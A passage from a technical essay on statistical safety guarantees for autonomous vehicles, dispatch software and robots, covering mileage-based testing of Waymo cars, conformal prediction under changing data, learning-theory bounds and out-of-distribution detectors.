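The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9. This gives n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε), or about 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But an assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, so the method can also require more testing than the rule of three.

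If one death occurs during testing, the same method requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million for the assessor who started at 90%. She never said how safe a good car would be, so under the worst prior, a good car is now nearly perfect. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the tested car is one of the dangerous ones. The assessor can rule out this prior only with more evidence about the car.

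The result depends heavily on the initial 90%. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, a shorter first version of the study, that finding support for strong enough prior beliefs about driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem". The method's advantage is that a regulator who receives a claim based on 69 million miles can see the 90% and ask where it came from.

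### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Its online safety hub has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June. The reduction is now 95%, or about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

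The 58 comes from police crash reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ a lot within a city. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can check the results against crash reports it must file with the federal government.

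Waymo's charts show 95% confidence intervals as error bars. For a count of 3, the exact Poisson method it uses for crash rates gives an interval of 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in classifying injuries. Waymo classifies injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If two such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 91%, so errors of this size would not overturn the result for serious injuries.

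Deaths are another matter. At the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. The rule of three and its extensions show what each possible count would establish:

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles | Compared with the human rate of 1.09 |
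|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | about equal |
| 1 | 1.75 | 60% higher |
| 2 | 2.32 | more than twice as high |

Even a perfect record would therefore only just show that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. To show that they are ten times safer, Waymo would need 2.75 billion miles without a death, which at its current 4 million miles a week would take about another twelve years. (The human rate is a national one that includes freeways, so the comparison is rough.)

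It is still reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a car that has 95% fewer serious crashes, assuming those crashes are not much deadlier than the serious crashes of human drivers. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Evidence like this could help an assessor justify a prior, but human drivers caused all of the reconstructed crashes, so they cannot include a fatal mistake that only software would make.

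### Situations missing from the record

None of this shows much about how safely a car would drive after an earthquake. Suppose a severe earthquake disrupts a city for three days once every 30 years. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would cover about 6.3 billion miles in those 30 years and, at a rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, cause 69 deaths. The average rate would be the same even if all 69 happened in the three days after the earthquake. If the test record contains no such days, the number of relevant trials is zero and the rule of three gives no bound. To show that a car has no more than one dangerous failure per 1,000 miles on earthquake-damaged streets, a company would need 3,000 representative miles on such streets without a dangerous failure.

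Miles that many cars drive on the same day are also not independent trials, because the cars share their software and much of their surroundings. Daniels and Tudor, who doubt that most software failure rates deserve any confidence, object that the statistics treat a million copies running for one hour the same as one copy running for a million hours. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and the rule of three then puts its failure rate below one in 11,000 hours with 95% confidence. It fails on 29 February 2020. The calculation is valid only if the test period is representative of real use, and four years without a leap day are not. But an engineer has to know that the date matters before she can notice the gap.

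A longer failure-free record can reduce an assessor's confidence if she doubts that the trials are independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who is not quite sure of independence. As failure-free trials accumulate, her guaranteed confidence rises at first, then falls and eventually approaches zero. This is because an unreliable system can also produce a very long run of successes if it stays in easy conditions, and she has to take that explanation more seriously as the run gets longer.

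An analyst can estimate how often a system will meet something missing from its records. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If a dispatch centre sorts 10,000 past calls into types and finds 50 types that occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next call belongs to a new type is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The reasoning is that 50 of the 10,000 calls are the only ones of their type, so a call picked at random from the records has a 0.5% chance of belonging to a type not found among the other 9,999.

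At 1,000 calls a day, this means about five calls a day of a type the centre has never seen. The rule of three gives a different figure because it limits the rate of any one specified type absent from the 10,000 calls, to about 0.03%. There may be many such types, and together they make up the 0.5%.

The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides calls into types, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new types are. Most importantly, it assumes that tomorrow's calls come from the same source as the 10,000 in the records. That is a fair assumption on an ordinary day, but after an earthquake far more than one call in 200 may be of a new type, and the old records can't be used to estimate how many more.

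### Updates and incomplete logs

The software usually changes even if the world stays the same. A bug fix can introduce a new bug, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. Zhao and colleagues fitted several growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of human drivers taking over from the software. The models were useful for predicting the next takeover and planning tests, but they offer little protection against a bad fix. They extrapolate a trend, so a disastrous update would not affect their predictions until the next failure.

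Conservative Bayesian inference allows an assessor to keep some of the earlier evidence after each update. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance it needed for 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the initial 90% confidence was in the old version's design and only partly carries over to the new one.

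At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, 19 million miles take about five weeks and 170 million take ten months. A company that releases major updates more often than that would never finish testing one version before releasing the next. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions in its crash comparison. It argues that this is common practice in safety research and that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each. It approves each new release through a separate review. The 95% reduction is therefore an average over past versions, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown.

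The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city, but the assessor's confidence is now that the new streets are no more dangerous than the old ones. Waymo had no serious crashes in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, while human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would still have had none about 15% of the time. Crashes with any injury are far more common, and the Atlanta figures for them already show a clear reduction.

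Finally, the strength of the evidence depends on what the log records. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail in two ways: it can brake for no reason, or it can miss a real danger. Many logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind. This omission doesn't affect the conservative calculation when there are no failures, but it can change the result greatly after just one. In one of their cases, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain her confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the calculation without that detail requires.

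The reason is similar to the one for a single death. An assessor who separates the two kinds of failure has to consider that a good monitor might almost never fail the way this one just did. If the log doesn't record the kind of failure, she sees only a total, and the failure looks less alarming. Her calculation is still the most cautious one for the data she has, but it is more optimistic than the one she would make if she knew the kind. Salako and Muhammad recommend that she do the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the worst result.

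Better logs are not always possible, because when a monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether there would have been one without it. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad also restrict their results to periods between major software updates or changes in the environment.

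## What do statistical guarantees promise when the data change?

Testing produces one figure for a whole system, but a dispatcher may also want to know how far to trust a single output, such as whether an ambulance predicted to arrive in ten minutes could take twenty. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Statisticians call the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer "coverage". The method works with any model, even a poor one.

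Its one assumption about the data is exchangeability, meaning that past and future cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from an unchanging source meet this assumption, but ambulance calls in a city where traffic gets worse every month don't, because later calls tend to take longer.

### How conformal prediction works

In the simplest version, developers train a model, freeze it, and then collect n calibration cases that the model has not seen. They decide what share of misses, α, they can accept. Then they follow three steps:

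1. Give each calibration case a score for how wrong the model was. For arrival times, this can be the error in minutes.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, output every answer that would have a score no higher than that.

Suppose a centre has nine calibration calls, and the software's predictions for them were off by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12 minutes. The centre accepts a miss rate of 20%, so k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 7 minutes. If the software predicts ten minutes for a new call, the centre can state a range of 3 to 17 minutes with 80% coverage. For 90% coverage, it must use the largest error, which raises the upper limit to 22 minutes. For 95%, k would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so only a range without limits would keep the guarantee.

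A margin of 7 minutes would have covered eight of the nine past calls, or 89%, so it may seem odd to claim only 80%. The reason is that the new call is a tenth case. The proof, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give in full, needs only the ranks of the errors. Put the new call's unknown error together with the nine known ones. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, so each rank has probability 1/10. The range contains the true arrival time exactly when the new error ranks eighth or lower, which has probability 8/10. In general the coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by no more than 1/(n + 1). (Ties between errors can only raise the coverage.)

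The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. Software that predicted ten minutes for every call would get the same coverage, but its ranges would be wider.

The 80% is an average over both new calls and the possible sets of calibration calls. With only nine calibration calls, there is about a 7% chance that they are so unrepresentative that the range covers fewer than 60% of later calls. With 999, the true coverage is nearly always between 77% and 83%.

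### Other losses, and robots that ask for help

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, is useful when counting only hits and misses is too crude. It bounds the average of any loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For example, dispatch software might send a few spare ambulances to every crash, and the loss might be the share of casualties who have to wait for a second wave. The dispatch centre replays its n calibration crashes with more and more spares until the sum of the losses plus 1, divided by n + 1, is no more than α. The extra 1 is the worst possible loss on the new crash. With 199 calibration crashes and α = 5%, the losses may add up to at most 9. The expected loss on the next crash is then no more than 5%, again because the next crash could equally well have been any of the 200.

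Sending more spare ambulances to a crash can never hurt its casualties, but it can hurt the city as a whole because those ambulances are unavailable for the next crash. A guarantee that treats each crash separately does not account for this.

In 2023 Ren and colleagues, at Princeton and Google DeepMind, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model lists possible next actions with a probability for each, and the robot keeps those above a calibrated threshold. The robot carries out the action if only one is left and asks a person to choose if there are several. In one example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

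If the set contains a right action in 90% of tasks, and the person always picks it when the robot asks, the robot chooses correctly in at least 90% of tasks. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on the lowest probability that the model gave to a right action at any step, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task. Lekeufack and colleagues later developed conformal decision theory, which doesn't use sets and instead adjusts how cautious a robot's decisions are according to the losses caused by earlier decisions.

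The guarantee for Ren's robots holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, and it doesn't limit how often a robot may ask for help. In unfamiliar conditions, the language model can be confident but wrong, so the robot acts without asking, or it can be uncertain, so the robot asks constantly. Constant asking is clearly better for a single robot, but San Francisco's blackout showed the problems that can arise when hundreds of machines ask at once.

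### An average over cases

Even when the data don't change, coverage is only an average over everyone the system serves. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% coverage. Her ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if those patients are rare enough and she is right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

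Each patient would prefer 95% coverage for people exactly like them, but without assumptions about the data, only useless prediction sets can guarantee it. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman: if a method has such coverage for every distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuously varying input. This is because no calibration case matches the new patient exactly, and without assumptions, this patient's outcome could be unrelated to those of similar patients. Researchers have since proved similar results for estimates of a patient's mean or median outcome, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes.

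A weaker requirement is 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fall in one group that makes up 10% of patients, they affect at most 5% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if it has to work for all such groups and all distributions.

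The crude method needs far more calibration data when the condition is rare. If disaster calls make up 0.1% of all calls, guaranteeing 90% coverage among them requires 99.99% coverage overall. The centre then needs at least 9,999 calibration calls to get a finite range, and with exactly that number, the largest error among them sets the width of the range for every call.

Naming a few groups in advance and calibrating each one separately needs much less data. Nine disaster calls are enough for a finite 90% range. But the centre has to know which groups matter and have data from each, so this helps with the kinds of disaster it has already had.

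### Reweighting past cases

If only the mix of inputs changes, calibration cases can be reweighted to match the new mix. Tibshirani and colleagues give each calibration case a weight proportional to w(x), the ratio of how likely its input is under the new conditions to how likely it was under the old ones. They also give the new case a weight and treat its error as infinite. They then compute the range from the weighted errors.

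They tested this on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from wing sections, with a coverage target of 90% and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage when the test data resembled the calibration data, but only 82.2% when they made some inputs more common in the test data. With the correct weights, average coverage rose to 90.8%, although it varied more from split to split.

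It varied more because unequal weights reduce the effective number of cases. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as (Σw)²/Σw². Suppose ten of 1,000 calibration calls are about accidents with many casualties, and a disaster raises the share of such calls from 1% to 50%. Each of the ten then has a weight of 50 and each routine call about 0.5, so the effective number of cases falls from 1,000 to about 40.

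The method has three requirements:

- The right answer for each input must stay the same. Reweighting can't help when a hospital closes its stroke unit.
- The old data must include every kind of input that the new conditions produce. As an input becomes rarer in the old data relative to the new, its own weight grows, and once that exceeds a share α of the total, the range becomes infinite.
- Somebody must know w(x), or estimate it accurately from a large number of new inputs.

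The last requirement is awkward in an emergency, because a centre that waits for thousands of calls to estimate the new mix will get its ranges after it needed them most. Estimating the mix can also do harm. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out that weights that depend on the data carry no guarantee if nothing has shifted.

The usual theory also assumes that the new mix of inputs is fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that this assumption fails when the new inputs depend on earlier data, as they do when a system learns from its records and then chooses what to try next. The title's claim is mathematically correct, but using the general result requires knowing how the data arise, and that knowledge is missing in novel conditions.

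### How much coverage a shift can cost

Even without the right weights, it is possible to bound the loss of coverage. If all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case from another, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A distance of 0.05 reduces a 90% guarantee to 85%.

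For data that change gradually, Barber and colleagues (2022) proved a more general bound. The user picks a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each past case in advance, usually higher for recent cases. Let Z be the whole sequence of cases including the new one, and Zⁱ the same sequence after the new case has swapped places with past case i. Then

lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where d is the total variation distance. The idea is that if nobody could tell that the new case had swapped places with an old one, the rank argument still nearly works. It is enough for the errors to look alike after the swap, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, shows in its proof. A new telephone system that changes how call records look therefore costs no coverage if the prediction errors stay the same.

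When the weights shrink by 1% with each step into the past, the method recovers gradually from a sudden change. If the change happened k calls ago and conditions have been stable since, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ. With a 90% target, the guarantee is zero for the first ten calls, only about 40% after 70, and back to 80% after about 230, or five and a half hours at 1,000 calls a day. Only finished calls count, because the centre must know the true arrival times.

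In practice, the losses were moderate on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, where ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of cases against a target of 90% and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the same data into random order, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%. It did worse on the 2020 US election, covering only 74.3% when they calibrated it on counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote in the rest of the country.

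These bounds are hard to use for safety for two reasons. First, they add the loss to the miss rate, so if a system may miss one case in 10,000, a loss of one percentage point raises this to 101 in 10,000. Second, the distance depends on the future distribution. Estimating the distance without knowing the two densities is impractical, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which proposes ways around the problem that use unlabelled data from the new conditions.

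Better distance measures help somewhat. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. In one example, the older bound allows for a coverage loss of 200 percentage points, while the newer one still supports an interval with 90% coverage in the long run. But this distance, too, depends on data that nobody has yet. Barber and colleagues note that if the new case comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the old data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

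### Guarantees for any sequence

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data arise. It corrects itself after each case. The software starts with the target miss rate α and afterwards works with an adjusted rate αₜ, which it updates by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.001.

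The guarantee holds because the adjusted rate αₜ never goes far outside the range from 0 to 1. If αₜ falls below 0, the software outputs every possible answer, so it can't miss and αₜ goes up again. If αₜ rises above 1, the software outputs nothing, so it must miss and αₜ goes back down. Adding up T updates shows that the average miss rate differs from α by exactly |α_{T+1} − α₁|/(γT), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. In the example, the share of misses is certain to lie between about 1% and 19% after 1,000 calls, and between about 9% and 11% after 10,000. These bounds hold during floods and earthquakes, and even if an adversary picks the calls.

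A guarantee that limits only the miss rate is not a complete answer to novelty, because a program can meet it without making useful predictions. For example, a program that outputs every possible arrival time for nine of every ten calls and nothing for the tenth misses exactly 10% of the time. A special case of a construction in Barber and colleagues' 2019 paper chooses between these two outputs at random, with a 90% chance of including every possible value, so it even has 90% coverage for each individual patient.

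Adaptive conformal inference can end up in nearly this state by itself. In a severe enough flood, every finite range is too short, because all the calibration errors come from dry days. After twelve misses in a row, αₜ is below zero and the software returns "any time at all". Nine such answers raise αₜ just enough to produce a finite range, which misses and pushes αₜ below zero again. The miss rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but the ranges tell dispatchers nothing useful. A centre that adds flood calls to its calibration data as they finish will get useful ranges again, but the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes.

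*Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing* (Talli, Popovski and Simeone, 2026) applies the same kind of correction to actions. In its setting, an agent in a data centre controls a robot without constantly receiving data from it. At each step the agent can either act on its estimate of the robot's state or probe, which means it uses extra communication to get the true state first. An "outage" is a step at which acting on the estimate would be worse than the best action by more than a set tolerance.

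The agent probes whenever its estimate of the chance of an outage exceeds a threshold. It also probes at random, with probability ρ, because otherwise it would never discover outages it did not expect. When a random probe reveals one, the threshold drops and the agent probes more often. When the agent correctly expects an outage, the threshold rises a little.

Talli and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of states, the share of outages without a probe is at most the target α plus a term that shrinks as outages accumulate. This bound holds with a chosen probability, calculated only over the randomness in the agent's own probes. They tested the agent in a simulation with 30 states and 100,000 steps. It met its target of missing at most 30% of outages whether its model of how the states change was accurate, overconfident or underconfident, while a policy trained specifically for the task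 missed as many as 40%.

The shrinking term can be large. With round numbers I chose for the settings (ρ = 0.1, a step size of 0.1 and 95% probability), the bound is above 100% after 100 outages, 61% after 1,000 and 33% after 100,000.

 

A system that people trust with their lives should have few outages, so its guarantee may stay empty for years. The guarantee also bounds only the share of outages without a probe. If a storm makes outages ten times as common, the number of bad actions can rise tenfold while that share stays on target.

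Two further assumptions matter in novel conditions. A probe must reveal the true state, and the agent must know the value of every action in every state. In the simulation, these values came from earlier training. If ambulances start queuing outside hospitals, an agent using values learned before the queues formed will misjudge its actions even when it knows exactly where every ambulance is.

### Bounds from learning theory

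An older line of work bounds a model's average error in new conditions instead of calibrating its individual outputs. The best-known result is the domain-adaptation bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in full in 2010. For a model that classifies inputs into two classes,

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ.

The term d measures the difference that models of the given type can detect between the old and new inputs. Half of d ranges from 0 to 1, and developers can estimate it from new inputs without knowing the right answers. The term λ is the error under the old conditions plus the error under the new ones, for the single model that minimizes this sum. Estimating λ requires right answers from the new conditions.

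Suppose the task is to decide whether a patient should go to the hospital whose stroke unit closed, and strokes make up 5% of calls. The calls look the same as before, so d = 0. But any single rule gets the strokes wrong either before or after the closure, so λ is at least 5%. Software with a 1% error before the closure can have a 6% error afterward, and a developer who looks only at the two terms she can measure would still expect 1%. When the inputs are also new, ½d can approach 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%.

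PAC-Bayes bounds, which Majumdar and colleagues have applied to robots since 2018, concern a robot that trains in N environments, such as rooms with different arrangements of obstacles. The designer starts with a probability distribution over possible controllers, P₀, chosen before training, and training turns it into another one, P. If failures cost between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

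average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution. With 1,000 environments, a KL of 10 and δ = 1%, the square root is about 0.10, so a robot that crashes in 5% of its training rooms will crash in no more than about 15% of new ones. Reducing the square root to 0.001 requires more than ten million environments, although tighter versions of the bound exist for robots that almost never fail in training.

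Majumdar and colleagues say these guarantees cover "novel environments", by which they mean rooms that the robot has not seen but that come from the same distribution as the training rooms. A room full of smoke breaks that assumption if no training room had smoke, and the formula has no term that increases to reflect the difference.

### Certifying language-model agents

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses conformal prediction to give an AI system a single "reliability level" for a task. The evaluator asks the system each question ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by size. Each question's score is the rank of the correct answer. The reliability level is the number of calibration questions on which the most common answer was correct, divided by one more than the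 total number of calibration questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gets 94.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, which corresponds to the most common answer being correct on 474 of 500 problems.

Mouzouni presents the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the most common answer will be correct in use, which seems too strong. The conformal theorem applies to a miss rate fixed in advance, whereas the reliability level is calculated from the calibration results. If a system is correct 90% of the time and an evaluator checks 50 answers, the low end of what Mouzouni suggests, there is a 43% chance that at least 46 are correct, which puts the reliability level above 90%. The reliability level is a reasonable estimate of accuracy, slightly cautious on average, but a buyer who wants a lower bound with stated confidence should use the methods for operational testing.

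The prediction sets for GPT-4.1 also missed their 90% coverage target on three of five benchmarks, with coverage of 83.8% on general-knowledge questions, 79.2% on film recommendations and 70.7% on programming. Mouzouni attributes this to questions that the model cannot solve. On 26.8% of the programming problems, none of its 20 attempts worked, so a set made up of the model's own answers couldn't contain a correct one. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the guarantee depends on the model's ability after all. Standard conformal prediction doesn't have this limit, because its sets can grow to include every possible answer. The general-knowledge result is also hard to interpret, because later comparisons in the same paper put the coverage at about 98%.

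All the tests used single questions with checkable answers, and none involved an agent that takes a series of actions, where an early mistake changes what it faces next. Mouzouni acknowledges that updating the model breaks exchangeability and that results on public benchmarks do not transfer to unfamiliar queries, and recommends recalibrating on questions from the domain where the system will work. This takes a person about an hour for a customer-support desk, but a dispatch centre preparing for an earthquake has no earthquake calls to check until one happens.

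## Can a system tell that it is outside the conditions it was built for?

The guarantees from testing and calibration hold only in conditions similar to those in which the data were collected. One remedy is a detector that flags when conditions differ too much, so that the system can slow down, stop or call a person. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

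### What the detectors measure

The simplest detectors use the model's confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. This takes almost no extra computation, but a model can be confident about an unfamiliar kind of input. The probabilities have to add up to 100% over the known answers, so a model for European traffic signs cannot assign any probability to "none of these". If a Chinese sign has the same shape as only one European sign, the model can give nearly all the probability to that sign.

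Other detectors measure distance in a feature space. Features are the numbers that a neural network computes from an input on the way to its answer. If f is the feature vector of a new input, and the training data have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes into account which features usually go together. Suppose the number of casualties in an accident and the number of people who phone it in have a correlation of 0.9. An accident two standard deviations above average on both has D² = 4.2. One that is two above on casualties and two below on callers has D² = 80, because that combination is unusual. The weakness is that the distance depends on the features a network keeps, and a network keeps only those that helped in training. A network that learned travel times from a year without floods may ignore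 water on the road and give a flooded street the same features as a dry one.

Density models estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution and raise an alarm when the density is low. However, they can give novel inputs a higher density than familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles did this for pictures of house numbers. This happens partly because the densest point of a distribution need not be typical of it. If an input consists of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers, the density is highest where all of them are zero, yet a real draw almost always lies about √1000, or 32, away from that point. An input of all zeros would therefore raise no alarm.

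An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to differ where the data contained little information, so the detector measures how much they differ. But it can miss a mistake that all the models share. If a hospital closes its stroke unit, five models trained on last year's emergency calls will all keep sending patients there.

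A variant that needs less computation compares a robot's current plan with the one it made a moment earlier. This check misses failures in which the robot consistently sticks to a useless plan. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore adds to this check a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge whether the robot is making progress.

Vision-language models can also assess whether a scene is abnormal, which helps when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar role. For example, a stop sign printed on a billboard requires no reaction, and a fire hose across a lane can look like flat debris. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) used a model to choose, from the start of a driving video, whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The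 monitor then compared that choice with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, it caught 85 of 110 wrong actions and raised false alarms on 15 of 125 acceptable ones. A simpler monitor that judged the video in one step caught 59 wrong actions and raised 9 false alarms.

The monitor typically failed by overlooking real danger. In a variant of the experiment, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to an actual hazard. It was also slow, taking a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre chip. A car at 30 miles per hour covers more than 600 metres in that time. A faster version is probably possible, since the experiment let the model use a lot of computation, but it might be less accurate.

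These models have trouble judging whether a robot has succeeded at a task, even after the attempt is over. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts are actually touching. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", and more reasoning did not correct this.

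### What familiar data can teach

Better engineering can fix some of these weaknesses, but any detector is also limited in what it can learn. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that no algorithm can learn from familiar data alone to detect every kind of novelty. Learning is possible only under restrictions on what the familiar and novel data may look like.

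To state this precisely, let D be a pair of distributions, one familiar and one novel, mixed in some unknown proportion. An algorithm A receives a sample S of n familiar cases and produces a detector. R_D(A(S)) is that detector's average loss on the mixture, and R*_D is the lowest loss that any detector of the chosen type could achieve. Detection is learnable for a collection of pairs if a single algorithm satisfies

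E[R_D(A(S)) − R*_D] ≤ ε(n)

for every pair in the collection, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. Fang and colleagues then show:

- If the collection contains all possible pairs, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the model type allows only one way of dividing inputs into familiar and novel.
- If familiar and novel inputs never overlap, detection can still be unlearnable. This happens when the model type has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), can flag any given input as novel, and can accept an unlimited number of inputs as familiar. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.
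- If only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each familiar distribution, one detector must come as close as desired to the lowest possible loss on the familiar data and on every novel distribution that might accompany them.

Overlap between familiar and novel cases causes trouble because the best decision depends on how common the novel cases are, which a system cannot learn from any amount of familiar data. Suppose calls about breathlessness make up 5% of ordinary calls and 50% of calls caused by a new epidemic. If the epidemic causes 1% of all calls, most breathless callers are ordinary patients, and a detector makes fewer errors by not flagging them. If it causes half of all calls, the detector should flag them.

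Even when familiar and novel cases do not overlap, any finite sample of familiar cases leaves gaps, and a gap might contain either familiar cases that nobody has recorded yet or novel ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that this ambiguity can prevent every algorithm from learning to tell the two apart, even if the amount of data it needs may vary from one problem to another.

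They also found conditions that make detection possible. One is that novel inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a recorded case and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the records grow. Detection is also learnable if the familiar and novel distributions don't overlap and at least one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

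These results help explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks, where the novel images tend to look very different from the familiar ones. They are less reassuring for an emergency, because they assume that novel cases lie at least a minimum distance from familiar ones. That assumption fails when the stroke unit closes, because the new calls are at distance zero from the old ones. The method with distance τ can also need an enormous amount of data. Suppose ten measurements describe each call, and each measurement is divided into ten steps. If the records need a case in most cells of the resulting grid, the method needs billions of calls.

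### Tuning on known anomalies

Developers can guarantee a detector's false-alarm rate much more easily than its detection rate. If they score 999 ordinary inputs and set the detector to raise an alarm only for scores above the 950th smallest, the next ordinary input has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm, by the rank argument behind conformal prediction. A similar guarantee for detection would require a representative sample of future anomalies, because a sample of known anomalies shows only how well the detector catches those. Any useful detector accepts some inputs, and if a new kind of anomaly always falls among them, the detector will never catch it.

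*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a detector on a simulated robot arm, using 500 ordinary starting situations and 1,400 altered ones. The seven kinds of alteration included a moved camera, different lighting and a new arrangement of objects. The detector caught 84.6% of the altered situations and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the ordinary ones. It caught every moved camera but only 61% of the new arrangements.

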